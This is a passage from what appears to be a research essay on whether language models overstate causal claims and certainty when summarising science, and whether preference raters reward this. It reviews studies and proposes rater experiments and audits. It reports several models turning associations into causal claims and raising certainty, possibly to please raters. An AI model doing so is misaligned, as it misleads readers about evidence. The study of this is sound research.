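The second figure is more informative because GPT-4.1 can't have copied a causal claim from an abstract that didn't contain one. The note about study design, which had not significantly changed human readers' summaries, reduced the share of GPT-4.1's summaries that were causal to 41.7%. When feedback about problems of interpretation was added to the note, the share fell to 30.3%. An explicit statement about the evidence thus affected GPT-4.1's summaries far more than the abstract's verbs did.

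In a follow-up experiment, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarised 100 articles under four instructions. When asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for the real-world significance of the research, all five models made unhedged causal claims more often than the articles' abstracts did. According to the study's abstract, quoted by Marginal Revolution, model summaries can drop hedges and also introduce causal claims where the article was strictly associational. A user who asked for a simple summary of the breakfast survey might well read that eating breakfast lowers depression.

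Another instruction asked for caution, and causal claims fell to an average of 5.0%. Silicon Canals reports that GPT-4.1 was the only model that did not improve, though a figure caption in the paper mentions no exception. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* confirms that some prompts led to fewer causal overstatements than in the abstracts. Most of these models can evidently describe findings as associations when a user asks for caution. But every article in the experiment was cross-sectional, so the result doesn't show whether the same request would also remove justified causal claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.

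Software judged which summaries were causal. If it counted borderline phrases such as "plays a role in" as causal, the true rates would be lower than the reported ones, but the large differences between instructions would probably remain.

Earlier work found lower rates in headlines. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024), three models wrote headlines for 100 abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of American patents. GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%, including headlines with "may" or "might". Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate. An earlier study found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people.

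Companies have since replaced all three models, and the task encouraged exaggeration by asking for a "catchy and engaging" headline. Some of the abstracts were also jokes, and a headline such as "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" may be a pun that nobody would take as a causal claim.

The team also told the models that the study had found a causal relationship. All three then wrote causal headlines more often, and the paper reports the largest increase, 17%, for GPT-4o-mini. The University of Pennsylvania team likewise says that models' summaries can shift with the user's attitudes and beliefs. Someone who asks whether breakfast helps with depression also hints at a causal belief, so users' questions may draw out more causal claims than neutral requests for a summary.

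### Changes in certainty and scope

Research on newer models has mostly measured certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models 397 one-sentence scientific findings to paraphrase or to rewrite as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients.

GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each original or its new version stated the main finding with more certainty. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers treated contradictory verdicts as ties. The table shows how often the certainty changed in either direction and the number of increases per decrease.

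| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, findings | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
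| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano raised it more often than it lowered it only in radiology, where Llama did the opposite. Larger models weren't consistently better. The full GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of the findings it rewrote as news, raising it in 15.1% and lowering it about twice as often. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% and raised it in 31.7%.

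These figures measure changes in certainty, which overlap only partly with causal overstatement. Changing "is associated with lower depression" to "may lower depression" adds a causal claim but would probably count as a decrease in certainty, and the reverse change would count as an increase. The study therefore can't show how often models turned an association into a causal claim.

People also found certainty hard to judge. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts correlated better with the average human judgment than a typical person's did (0.47 against 0.34), so the model is a reasonable tool for comparing averages but not for settling single cases. If people disagree this much when asked directly about certainty, preference raters who are only looking for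 the better answer will probably respond to it even less consistently.

After studying sentences, Belem and colleagues tested models on 500 academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of claims, but they increased it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they decreased it. The researchers call this initial evidence because they have not checked their method for longer texts against human judgments as thoroughly as they have the one for sentences.

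Models can also exaggerate a finding by making it more general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: statements about whole categories of people or things, results in the present tense, and recommendations to act. The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. In the models' summaries of clinical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high as in summaries by human experts.

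A model that turns "breakfast lowered symptoms in this trial" into "breakfast lowers symptoms" makes the claim broader but not more causal. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that whether this is a mistake depends on what readers think summaries are for. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* adds that their study concentrated on medical research and that its human-written summaries may differ from those written for the public.

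Isch and colleagues and Belem and colleagues tested newer models, but neither group repeated this measurement. Claude models had the lowest rates of overgeneralisation in 2025, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest rates of changed certainty in news rewriting. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they removed most of the randomness from a model's output, whereas Belem and colleagues found that a similar setting changed certainty more often. How often a model exaggerates in one way is therefore a poor predictor of how often it exaggerates in another.

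### Causal wording in the source literature

Models may overstate causation because the papers they learn from do. Isch and colleagues used software to classify 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles and found that 46% described their results in causal language in the title or abstract. The share stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and then rose to over 60% by 2024, when it ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research.

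Both the classifier and the selection of articles were imperfect. Silicon Canals reports that the classifier's training labels probably missed some causal language. But when two of the researchers checked a sample of articles from prestigious journals, only 68% were strictly cross-sectional, so some of the causal claims may have had better support than the count implies.

Health research has the same problem. *Position* (2024), a paper on how scientists use causal methods, cites an analysis of about 38,000 observational studies in the medical database PubMed. About 32% used direct causal language, and most of those used it only in their conclusions. The paper also cites a review of the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015. Experts judged the language too strong in 34% of the academic papers and 48% of the media articles.

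If a model's training texts overstate causation, the model will sometimes write "lowers" where "is associated with lower" is correct, even if nobody has ever rated its answers. GPT-4.1 wrote causal summaries of abstracts that reported only associations, so it can't have copied the causal claims from those abstracts. But it could have learned from thousands of similar papers that summaries of such research usually make causal claims.

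Both the literature and the raters could contribute. Suppose a model initially made causal claims in 46% of its answers about cross-sectional research, the same rate as in the abstracts. Training with the 53% rater preference and the β of 0.1 from the breakfast example would raise that share to about 74%. A different model might already have been at 74% because of the text it was trained on, and would end up at the same rate if its raters had no preference.

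Models may also influence the literature. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models became widely used. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" stayed level. According to *SciZoom*, this is consistent with models removing caution from text that researchers ask them to help write. Preference data show a similar pattern, since hedged texts lost more often but strengthened ones gained no advantage. Research habits may have changed over the same years for other reasons. But if models are making papers less cautious, the next models will train on literature that already reflects some effects of earlier preference training.

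### Simple language and journalistic style

The follow-up by Isch and colleagues gives good evidence that requests for simplicity make overstatement worse. The models and articles stayed the same while the instructions changed, so the instructions account for the difference. Raters may still have influenced its size, because preference training can affect how a model responds to a request for plain language, for example if raters had preferred short, direct answers to similar requests.

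However, simplifying doesn't always make claims stronger. Four of the five models that Belem and colleagues tested changed certainty less often when they simplified radiology sentences for patients than when they paraphrased them. Shortening also did not appear to fully explain the changes in certainty, based on regression controls and comparisons of texts of similar length.

General appeals for accuracy don't seem to help. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled compared with a simple request for a summary. Belem and colleagues had more success with a specific instruction to preserve certainty. It made increases in certainty about as common as decreases, though around 40% of the rewritten findings still differed in certainty from the originals.

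Models might also overstate claims because they imitate journalists. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, all five models changed the certainty of claims more often when writing as if for a newspaper than when paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest increases, and they often used openings from science news ("Scientists have") and strong verbs such as "discovered".

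But journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals only 23.9% of the time, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The comparison is loose because journalists had more context and different aims, but models that just reproduced average science news should have come closer to the journalists' rate. Imitating news also doesn't explain why plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of findings.

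The headline experiments had similar results. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, the models wrote only as journalists. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up, used 1,000 abstracts and added a second role, a senior researcher announcing the findings on a university website. GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines 35.4% of the time as a journalist and 30.1% as a researcher. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rates were 28.9% and 30.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate in both roles, with 17.5% as a journalist. The role made little difference, but both versions asked for a headline, and universities also want publicity.

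### Separating out preference training

Preference training does not always lead to frequent overstatement. Anthropic has used human preferences since its early work on Claude, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the fewest causal headlines. Other companies may have used less careful raters or different instructions, so this comparison doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of overstatement.

Belem and colleagues discuss preference training and writing conventions learned from papers and news as possible reasons that models raise certainty, but don't choose between them. They also asked the models how far they supported each scientific finding, and found no meaningful link between that support and whether the rewritten version was more or less certain.

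To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to compare the same model just before and just after it, using the same questions, instructions and sampling settings. The questions should have only weak observational evidence behind them. The earlier version should already have learned from example answers how to follow instructions. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it, so using it would confuse the effect of learning to answer with the effect of learning what raters like.

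Zhou and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of preference training on causal overstatement. They compared models with and without RLHF, but they counted hedges and strengtheners rather than causal claims. Isch and colleagues and Carro and colleagues studied causal summaries and headlines, but they compared different companies' models or successive releases. Such models can differ in their training texts, size and instructions as well as in their preference data.

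Even a clear rise in causal overstatement after preference training wouldn't prove that raters favoured causal claims, because they might only have favoured short answers. To help separate these effects, researchers could train a third version of the model from the same starting point and on the same preference data, after balancing the data so that causal wording no longer predicted which answer won among answers of similar length and quality.

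Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model made unsupported causal claims in 46% of its answers, the model with ordinary preference training in 74%, and the model trained on balanced data in 60%. The link between causal wording and raters' choices would then account for 14 points of the 28-point rise, and everything else in preference training would account for the other 14. If the model trained on balanced data also reached 74%, that link would explain none of the rise.

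Researchers would also need to ask all three versions of the model about well-established causes, such as smoking, to check whether balancing the data also made it avoid justified causal claims.

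## Experiments that would test the question directly

No direct test of causal wording on preference raters appears to exist, but several experiments come close, and a test could borrow from them.

*Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (Law, Lo and colleagues, 2021) showed 200 crowd workers a computer system's answers to questions such as why Mississippi has a high poverty rate. Every answer claimed a cause, for example that low employment "may be a factor that leads to" the poverty. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw a scatterplot, a description of the correlation or a warning that correlation is not causation. The table shows their average agreement with the claims on a scale from −3 to +3.

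| Shown with the claim | Reasonable claims | Hard to judge | Unreasonable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.95 | 0.04 | −1.44 |
| Scatterplot | 2.04 | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| Scatterplot and description | 2.13 | 1.20 | −0.26 |
| Scatterplot, description and warning | 1.65 | 0.62 | −0.55 |

The scatterplots showed only correlations, yet they made doubtful claims more believable. Adding the warning significantly lowered agreement with the reasonable claims but not with the others. The warning did make workers less willing to treat a scatterplot of an unnamed variable as proof of a cause. None of these effects appeared in a second experiment that used only reasonable claims. Workers rated one answer at a time, and every answer made a causal claim, so the experiments can't show whether a rater would prefer an answer that claimed only an association.

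In *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, Ambuehl and Thysen asked participants to choose between conflicting causal interpretations of the same correlational data. Some participants followed the interpretation that promised the best outcome, some chose cautiously, and others judged which one fitted the data. All the interpretations were causal, but an attractive promise could also sway people who rate model answers. "Eating breakfast lowers depression" offers an easy remedy, so a direct test should also include causal claims that nobody would welcome.

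The best procedure to adapt is that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who paired answers that differed in a single feature, such as jargon. Their raters could declare a tie, had to give a reason for each choice, and judged at most three pairs per feature. A new experiment could keep most of this procedure and vary the causal wording instead.

### Pairs that differ only in the relation claimed

To stop raters from choosing the causal answer for its brevity, the experiment could use these two sentences:

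- Eating breakfast is responsible for lower depression.
- Eating breakfast is associated with lower depression.

"Is responsible for" and "is associated with" have the same number of words and letters, and neither contains a hedge. "Is responsible for" is a little stiff, which could lose it some votes, so the experiment should use several phrases. "Leads to" and "goes with" would make another pair. Some raters should also compare the more natural "lowers" with "is associated with lower". If raters prefer "lowers" by a wider margin than the other causal phrases, its brevity or directness probably helps.

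Everything else in the two answers should be identical. The main pairs should leave out mechanisms such as steadier blood sugar. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* found that an explanation can make people read a correlational study as causal. The main pairs should also leave out advice to start eating breakfast, which implies causation whichever verb the answer uses.

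For longer answers, a language model could write one version from the other, but it may change more than the researchers asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when told to change only some other feature of a text. If raters then preferred the rewritten text, it might only be because of the better spelling.

Reber and colleagues rewrite each answer twice, so that incidental changes such as corrected spelling appear in both of the versions they compare. Bharadwaj and colleagues did the same for features such as jargon. In this experiment, raters would compare a causal rewrite with an associational version made from it, and would never see the original.

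The method works if the model makes the same unintended changes in both directions. Edits to causal wording may not meet that condition, because a model could add advice when it strengthens a claim and add "may" when it weakens one. Researchers should therefore read every pair and remove any difference other than the chosen phrase.

Asking people whether the two versions are similar isn't enough. *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations* (2026) describes a check on 50 post titles that used causal language. For each one, people saw two titles without such language, one specially matched to the original and one ordinary, and picked the one closer in meaning. They picked the matched title 92% of the time, but a title chosen this way could still differ from the original in certainty or detail.

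### Varying the evidence

Raters can respond to the strength of the evidence only if they know something about it, so both answers in a pair should open with the same description of an invented study. For half the raters, the breakfast answers could begin, "Researchers asked 4,000 adults about their meals and their mood." For the rest, they could begin, "Researchers randomly assigned 4,000 adults to eat or skip breakfast for three months, then asked about their mood." The causal sentence overstates the evidence from the survey but is a fair reading of the trial.

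Pairing each question with both an observational study and a trial means that differences between topics can't explain a difference in the results. Each rater would see some questions with an observational study and others with a trial. The questions should cover health, science and society, for example whether breakfast affects depression, whether street lighting reduces the number of moths and whether smaller classes raise grades. For the moth question, the observational study could compare lit and unlit streets, and the trial could switch off the lights on randomly chosen streets.

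Raters' prior beliefs could still outweigh the effect of the wording. Law and colleagues dealt with this by first asking 100 crowd workers to label 90 causal claims as reasonable, unreasonable or uncertain. A similar survey would help researchers choose claims that people find plausible but don't already take for granted. Researchers should tell raters at the end that the studies were invented, especially for the health questions.

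To make the test more realistic, some raters should see the pairs without the opening sentence, since many chatbot answers don't describe any study. A few pairs should also concern well-established causes such as smoking, where observational evidence justifies the causal answer. Otherwise, raters could get a perfect score by rejecting every causal claim based on a survey.

### What each result would mean

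Raters reward overstatement if they prefer the causal answer more than half the time when the evidence is observational. They are insensitive to the type of evidence if they prefer the causal answer equally often with a survey and with a trial. Either can happen without the other. The percentages below are invented examples.

| Causal answer wins, survey | Causal answer wins, trial | Reading |
|---|---|---|
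| 60% | 60% | Raters reward overstatement and take no account of the evidence |
| 55% | 70% | Raters reward overstatement, but reward justified causal claims more |
| 50% | 65% | Raters favour causal wording only when a trial supports it |
| 40% | 65% | Raters penalise overstatement and reward justified causal claims |
| 50% | 50% | Raters have no average preference and take no account of the evidence |
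| 40% | 40% | Raters avoid causal wording even when a trial supports it |
| 60% | 50% | Raters favour causal wording only where it is unjustified, which would suggest a fault in the materials |

An even split in both columns would be the hardest result to interpret. Raters might have overlooked the wording, or opposite preferences might have cancelled out. In the second case, individual raters would consistently favor one wording or the other.

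The 60% in the first row could also come from raters who believed a survey can prove a cause, so the experiment needs more groups of raters to distinguish between these explanations.

### Hedges, caveats, sources and questions

One group should compare all four breakfast answers, firm and hedged, causal and associational. This makes six possible pairs, from which researchers can estimate a score for each answer with the Bradley–Terry formula:

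score = c × causal + h × hedged + k × (causal and hedged)

Each term in words is 1 if the answer has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Here c is the value of a causal claim in a firm answer, h is the value of a hedge in an associational answer, and k is any additional effect of hedging a causal claim. Suppose c is 0.20 and h is −0.12. The firm causal answer would then beat the firm associational one 55% of the time. If k were zero, the hedged causal answer would beat the firm associational one 52% of the time, because 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. If raters read "may lower" as no more causal than "is associated with", as headline readers did, k would be about −0.20 and the hedged causal answer would win only 47% of the time.

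A second group should judge pairs in which the associational answer includes a design caveat. The other answer needs an unimportant sentence, perhaps about when the survey took place, to keep the lengths equal. Adding the caveat to one of two identical associational answers would measure the effect of the caveat alone. The experiment should also compare a general warning, "correlation is not causation", with a caveat about the particular study, because the general warning used by Law and colleagues lowered agreement mainly with reasonable claims.

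Some raters, chosen at random, should be able to open a summary of the study. The analysis should compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. Comparing raters who opened the summary with those who ignored it would be misleading, because people who open sources are probably more careful anyway.

Finally, the experiment should vary the question put to raters. Each rater would be asked throughout to choose either the "better" answer, the "more helpful" one or the "more accurate" one. If the causal answer won on helpfulness but lost on accuracy for survey evidence, raters would seem to recognise the overstatement and find it useful anyway. If it also won on accuracy, they would seem to misjudge what a survey can show.

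Ghafouri and colleagues, who question whether raters' choices reflect real preferences, give another reason to vary what raters are asked. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so checking whether raters repeat their choices would not reveal the disagreement.

Developers who use LLM judges could run the same pairs through them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that LLM judges avoided ties even when the answers were matched in quality, and that an assertive tone made them more likely to choose the worse answer. The judges did better when they scored each answer separately. An LLM judge should therefore see each pair in both orders and also score the answers one at a time.

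### Whether raters noticed the difference

After their last choice, raters should see a few of the pairs again and say which answer claims more strongly that eating breakfast would change someone's mood. They should be able to answer "neither". Asking earlier would draw their attention to the verbs.

Raters should also judge, in a separate question, which answer sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues used a similar task, in which each person compared 20 pairs of texts on a five-point scale. People had to agree with the majority on at least four of five practice examples before they could start. This screening suits a study that needs good judges of certainty, but this experiment should keep the raters who fail it and report their choices separately, because people who miss differences in certainty also supply preference data.

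Raters who notice the difference in wording may also be better educated or more patient, so their choices could differ for those reasons instead. Researchers can avoid this problem by highlighting the phrases that differ for a randomly chosen half of the raters. If highlighting made the associational answer more popular when the evidence came from a survey, many raters had probably overlooked the difference. If it made the causal answer more popular, raters probably liked the stronger claim once they saw it.

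Raters notice wording more easily when two answers are nearly identical than they would in ordinary work. Another group of raters should therefore compare two ordinary, separately written answers to the same question, with the causal phrase added to one at random. The phrase would often matter less here. If one answer would win 80% of the time on its other merits, a log-odds advantage of 0.20 from the phrase would raise that only to 83%.

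### Ties and repeated choices

Some raters will see no reason to prefer either breakfast answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites research suggesting that forced choices can hide such indecision, and finds that ignoring ties makes it harder to learn what people prefer. A tie option would show how common indecision is. Because some developers don't allow ties, a separate group of raters should have to choose one answer.

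Ties are common when answers are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, rising to 21.1% for models with nearly equal support. Answers that differ in one phrase could tie even more often.

How researchers count ties can change the result. Suppose 40 out of 100 choices favour the causal answer, 32 favour the associational one and 28 are ties. The causal answer wins 56% of the time if the researchers drop the ties, and 54% if they count each tie as half a vote for each answer. They should fix the rule in advance and publish all three counts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* warns that dropping ties makes a preference look easier to detect than it is.

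A choice may also be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person had scored an identical exchange more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeated cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100:

| Explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rater had no real opinion | 25 |
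| The rater formed an opinion on the spot | 14 |
| Something went wrong in the task, such as careless reading | 4 |
| The rater had a real but unsettled opinion | 1 |

These figures describe only inconsistent scores, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless. The researchers also had to infer each explanation from the content and the scores. Wording also mattered in a second dataset, where 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points even though the two prompts about harmful requests meant the same thing.

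In the breakfast experiment, raters should see four of their pairs again much later, with the answers' positions swapped. A rater who always picks the answer on the left would choose a different answer the second time. Four repeats are too few to judge one person, since someone who guesses will pick the same answer both times in all four pairs about 6% of the time. Across a few hundred people, the repeats would show whether preferences are stable.

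Asking each rater to judge the same pair of answers twice would distinguish between two kinds of crowd that both give the causal answer a 55% win rate. In one, every rater picks the causal answer with a probability of 55% each time. In the other, 55% of raters always pick it and the rest never do. Raters in the first crowd would repeat their choice about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), while those in the second would always repeat it.

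Researchers shouldn't remove inconsistent raters before the main analysis, because an ordinary preference dataset would include their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters also judged content as less harmful, so removing them changes the result as well as reducing noise. The experiment should report results with and without them. Screening raters by background can't replace checking their consistency, because demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

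### How many choices the test needs

Suppose the true preference for the causal answer is 55%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the experiment needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

independent choices. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance.

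Choices by the same person aren't independent. If each rater makes 20 choices and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, meaning that stable differences between raters account for 5% of the variation, the number of choices needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The table gives the number of choices for several aims, excluding ties.

| Aim | Independent choices | With 20 choices per rater |
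|---|---|---|
| Distinguish 55% from 50% | 780 | 1,530 |
| Distinguish 53% from 50% | 2,180 | 4,250 |
| Detect a five-point difference between survey and trial evidence | 3,140 | depends on the design |
| Show that the difference is smaller than five points | 3,430 | depends on the design |

The last row matters for any claim that raters are insensitive to evidence. Such a claim needs an estimate precise enough to rule out a difference that would matter, because a small sample can fail to detect a real difference. The calculation assumes that the true difference is zero.

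In the last two rows, the effect of clustering depends on how surveys and trials are divided among raters. If each rater judges equal numbers of both, a general preference for causal wording affects both results and cancels out of the difference. But raters will also vary in how much they respond to the evidence, so researchers should collect more data than the minimum.

The number of questions matters as much as the number of raters. Some questions will favour causal wording more than others, and thousands of raters can't correct for an unrepresentative handful. If R raters make N choices about Q questions, the equivalent number of independent choices is

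1 / (0.05/R + 0.05/Q + 0.90/N)

where raters and questions each account for 5% of the variation. With 240 raters, 120 questions and 2,400 choices based on surveys, the result is 1,000, comfortably above 780. With only 12 questions, the same 2,400 choices would be worth about 210.

A reasonable main experiment would therefore have 240 raters make 20 choices each, for a total of 4,800 choices across 120 questions, half with surveys and half with trials. At $1 per judgment, the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, the choices would cost $4,800 before platform fees and repeated pairs. Within health, science or society alone, the survey choices would provide about as much information as 390 independent choices, enough to detect a preference of roughly 57% but not a smaller one.

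Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 judgments per feature. Even if these were all independent, a test of that size could reliably detect only preferences of about 58% or more, which is larger than any penalty for hedging alone would suggest. Law and colleagues had to exclude and replace 123 participants to reach 200 usable ones, so a crowd experiment should plan to recruit extra participants.

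### A cheaper audit of existing choices

Researchers could instead look for causal wording in existing preference data. Hou and colleagues did this for citations in two datasets of answers to scientific questions. They used SciArena, which contains choices by 102 researchers, and a part of ResearchQA that contains choices by annotators with doctoral-level training.

They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates average effects while allowing for differences between groups, such as the models that wrote the answers or the subjects of the questions. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature relative to the other answer.

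| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Greater length | −1.2 points, not significant | +21.4 points |
| More content missing from the other answer | +4.2 points | not significant |
| Citations that didn't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |

The results for length show how much such estimates can depend on the dataset. An audit of causal wording should therefore cover several datasets, including some labelled by non-experts.

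The audit would start by selecting questions about causes and effects. People or a language model would then label each answer's main claim as causal or associational, without knowing which answer won. They would record hedges separately, although people agree only weakly on how certain a text sounds.

Experiments should record caveats separately. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives a three-part definition: saying that the evidence can't establish a cause, naming a specific reason such as a confounder, and suggesting research that could settle the matter. Counting these elements would give each answer a caution score from 0 to 3.

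Researchers could then fit

log odds that A wins = a + b × causal + d × (causal × observational) + controls + group differences

"Causal" is 1 if only answer A makes a causal claim, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they match. "Observational" is 1 if the claim rests only on observational evidence and 0 if trials support it. The constant a allows for a habit of choosing the first answer, b is the coefficient on "causal", and d is the coefficient on the product of "causal" and "observational". A positive b + d would mean that causal answers tend to win where the evidence is observational. A d near zero would mean that the type of evidence makes little difference to whether raters favor causal answers. The controls would include length, hedges, caveats and factual errors.

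Finding enough usable pairs could be difficult. If the two answers claimed different relations in 5% of the 12,249 SciArena comparisons, only about 610 pairs would remain, and someone would still have to assess the evidence behind each claim.

Even a large audit could not show that causal wording made raters choose an answer, because an audit does not assign the wording at random. Suppose raters ignore causal wording but like clear recommendations, and an answer with one beats an answer without one 60% of the time. If only the causal answer has a clear recommendation in 60% of pairs, and neither answer has one in the rest, causal answers will win 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) even though their wording had no effect.

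Controlling for recommendations would fix this example, but not a case where the causal answers were better in a way nobody recorded. Adding every available control can also mislead. If causal wording makes an answer seem more helpful and raters choose it for that reason, adjusting for how helpful it seems would hide part of the effect. Hou and colleagues say their own results are correlations and don't show what caused the choices.

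Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn from a feature that predicts raters' choices without causing them, so an audit would still be useful to developers.

An audit could also supply material for an experiment. Hou and colleagues edited the reference lists of ResearchQA answers and showed the edited answers to LLM judges. Scrambling the titles or changing the years lowered the judges' preference for the edited answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points, depending on the judge and the edit. To test causal wording in a similar way, researchers could take a few hundred real pairs of answers, change the claim in one answer chosen at random, and ask new crowd raters which answer they prefer. They should both soften causal claims and strengthen associational ones because, as Reber and colleagues point out, adding a feature to answers that lack it may not have the same effect as removing it from answers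 that have it.

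## Expert raters and better-informed raters

If crowd raters reward causal overstatement because they don't know what a survey can show, professional researchers might choose better. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, especially in assertive answers. But an experiment with psychologists suggests that experts may react more to a causal verb than to the underlying claim.

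### How psychologists judged the two wordings

In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (2023), Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues recruited 142 people online, mostly psychology faculty, postdocs and doctoral students. Each read abstracts of two invented observational studies. One related children's scientific reasoning in kindergarten to later college attendance, and the other related third-grade reading skills to test scores eight years later.

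Everyone saw one abstract in causal wording and the other in associational wording. In the first study, better reasoning "causes" a seven-point rise in the chance of attending college in the causal version and "predicted" the same rise in the associational version. Both versions ended with the same policy advice, that more and better early science teaching would improve children's prospects, although this advice makes sense only if the relation is causal.

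Participants rated the quality of each study's design and analysis from 1 to 5, and then how strongly the study supported the advice. The table shows how much higher they rated abstracts with associational wording.

| Ratings included | Study quality | Support for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, both abstracts | 0.44 points (0.54 SD) | 0.20 points (0.20 SD) |
| Everyone's, first abstract only | 0.48 points (0.59 SD) | 0.20 points (0.23 SD), not significant |
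| First 100 people recruited | 0.34 points (0.48 SD) | 0.16 points (0.16 SD), not significant |
| The 55 people who met all the planned criteria | 0.53 points (0.80 SD) | 0.25 points (0.27 SD), not significant |

The paper's summary gives the range for quality as 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations (SD), but 0.34 is the smallest difference in points, and the smallest in SD is 0.48. The difference in support for the advice came entirely from the science abstract (2.31 against 1.94). For the reading abstract, the two wordings scored almost the same (2.18 against 2.20).

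The two versions of each abstract described the same data and analysis, so their quality ratings should have been equal. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues suggest that participants saw causal wording as a breach of their field's norms, or that it reminded them of other possible explanations. Preference raters, by contrast, judge the wording as part of the answer, so an expert is right to mark down "Eating breakfast lowers depression" for overstating what a survey found.

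The penalty could be large enough to matter in training. If researchers always chose the text they would rate higher, a difference of 0.48 to 0.80 SD would lead them to choose the associational version about 63% to 71% of the time. This assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution and that a person's ratings of the two texts are unrelated. The estimate is rough because participants rated studies rather than answers to a question.

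Participants were also sceptical of the policy advice, rating its support at about 2.2 out of 5 on average, close to "weakly". The careful wording did not make them any more sceptical, although avoiding causal words is supposed to warn readers against causal conclusions.

A chatbot might write, "Eating breakfast is associated with lower depression, so people with low mood should start eating it." The verb is appropriate for survey data, but the advice assumes that breakfast helps. An expert who judges answers by their verbs could prefer this one to "Eating breakfast lowers depression", even though both lead the reader to the same conclusion. A model trained on such choices might learn to soften its verbs but keep the unsupported advice.

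Not all the participants recognised the careful wording, either. When the researchers asked how many of the two abstracts used explicitly causal language, 63 people correctly answered one, while 53 said both. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues suspect that many participants took "predict" to imply causation. Some may instead have been thinking of the policy advice, which was causal in both abstracts.

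The experiment used volunteers and tested only "predict", not "is associated with". The researchers also deliberately excluded laypeople, so the experiment can't show whether psychologists judge causal wording better than a crowd would.

### The argument over avoiding causal language

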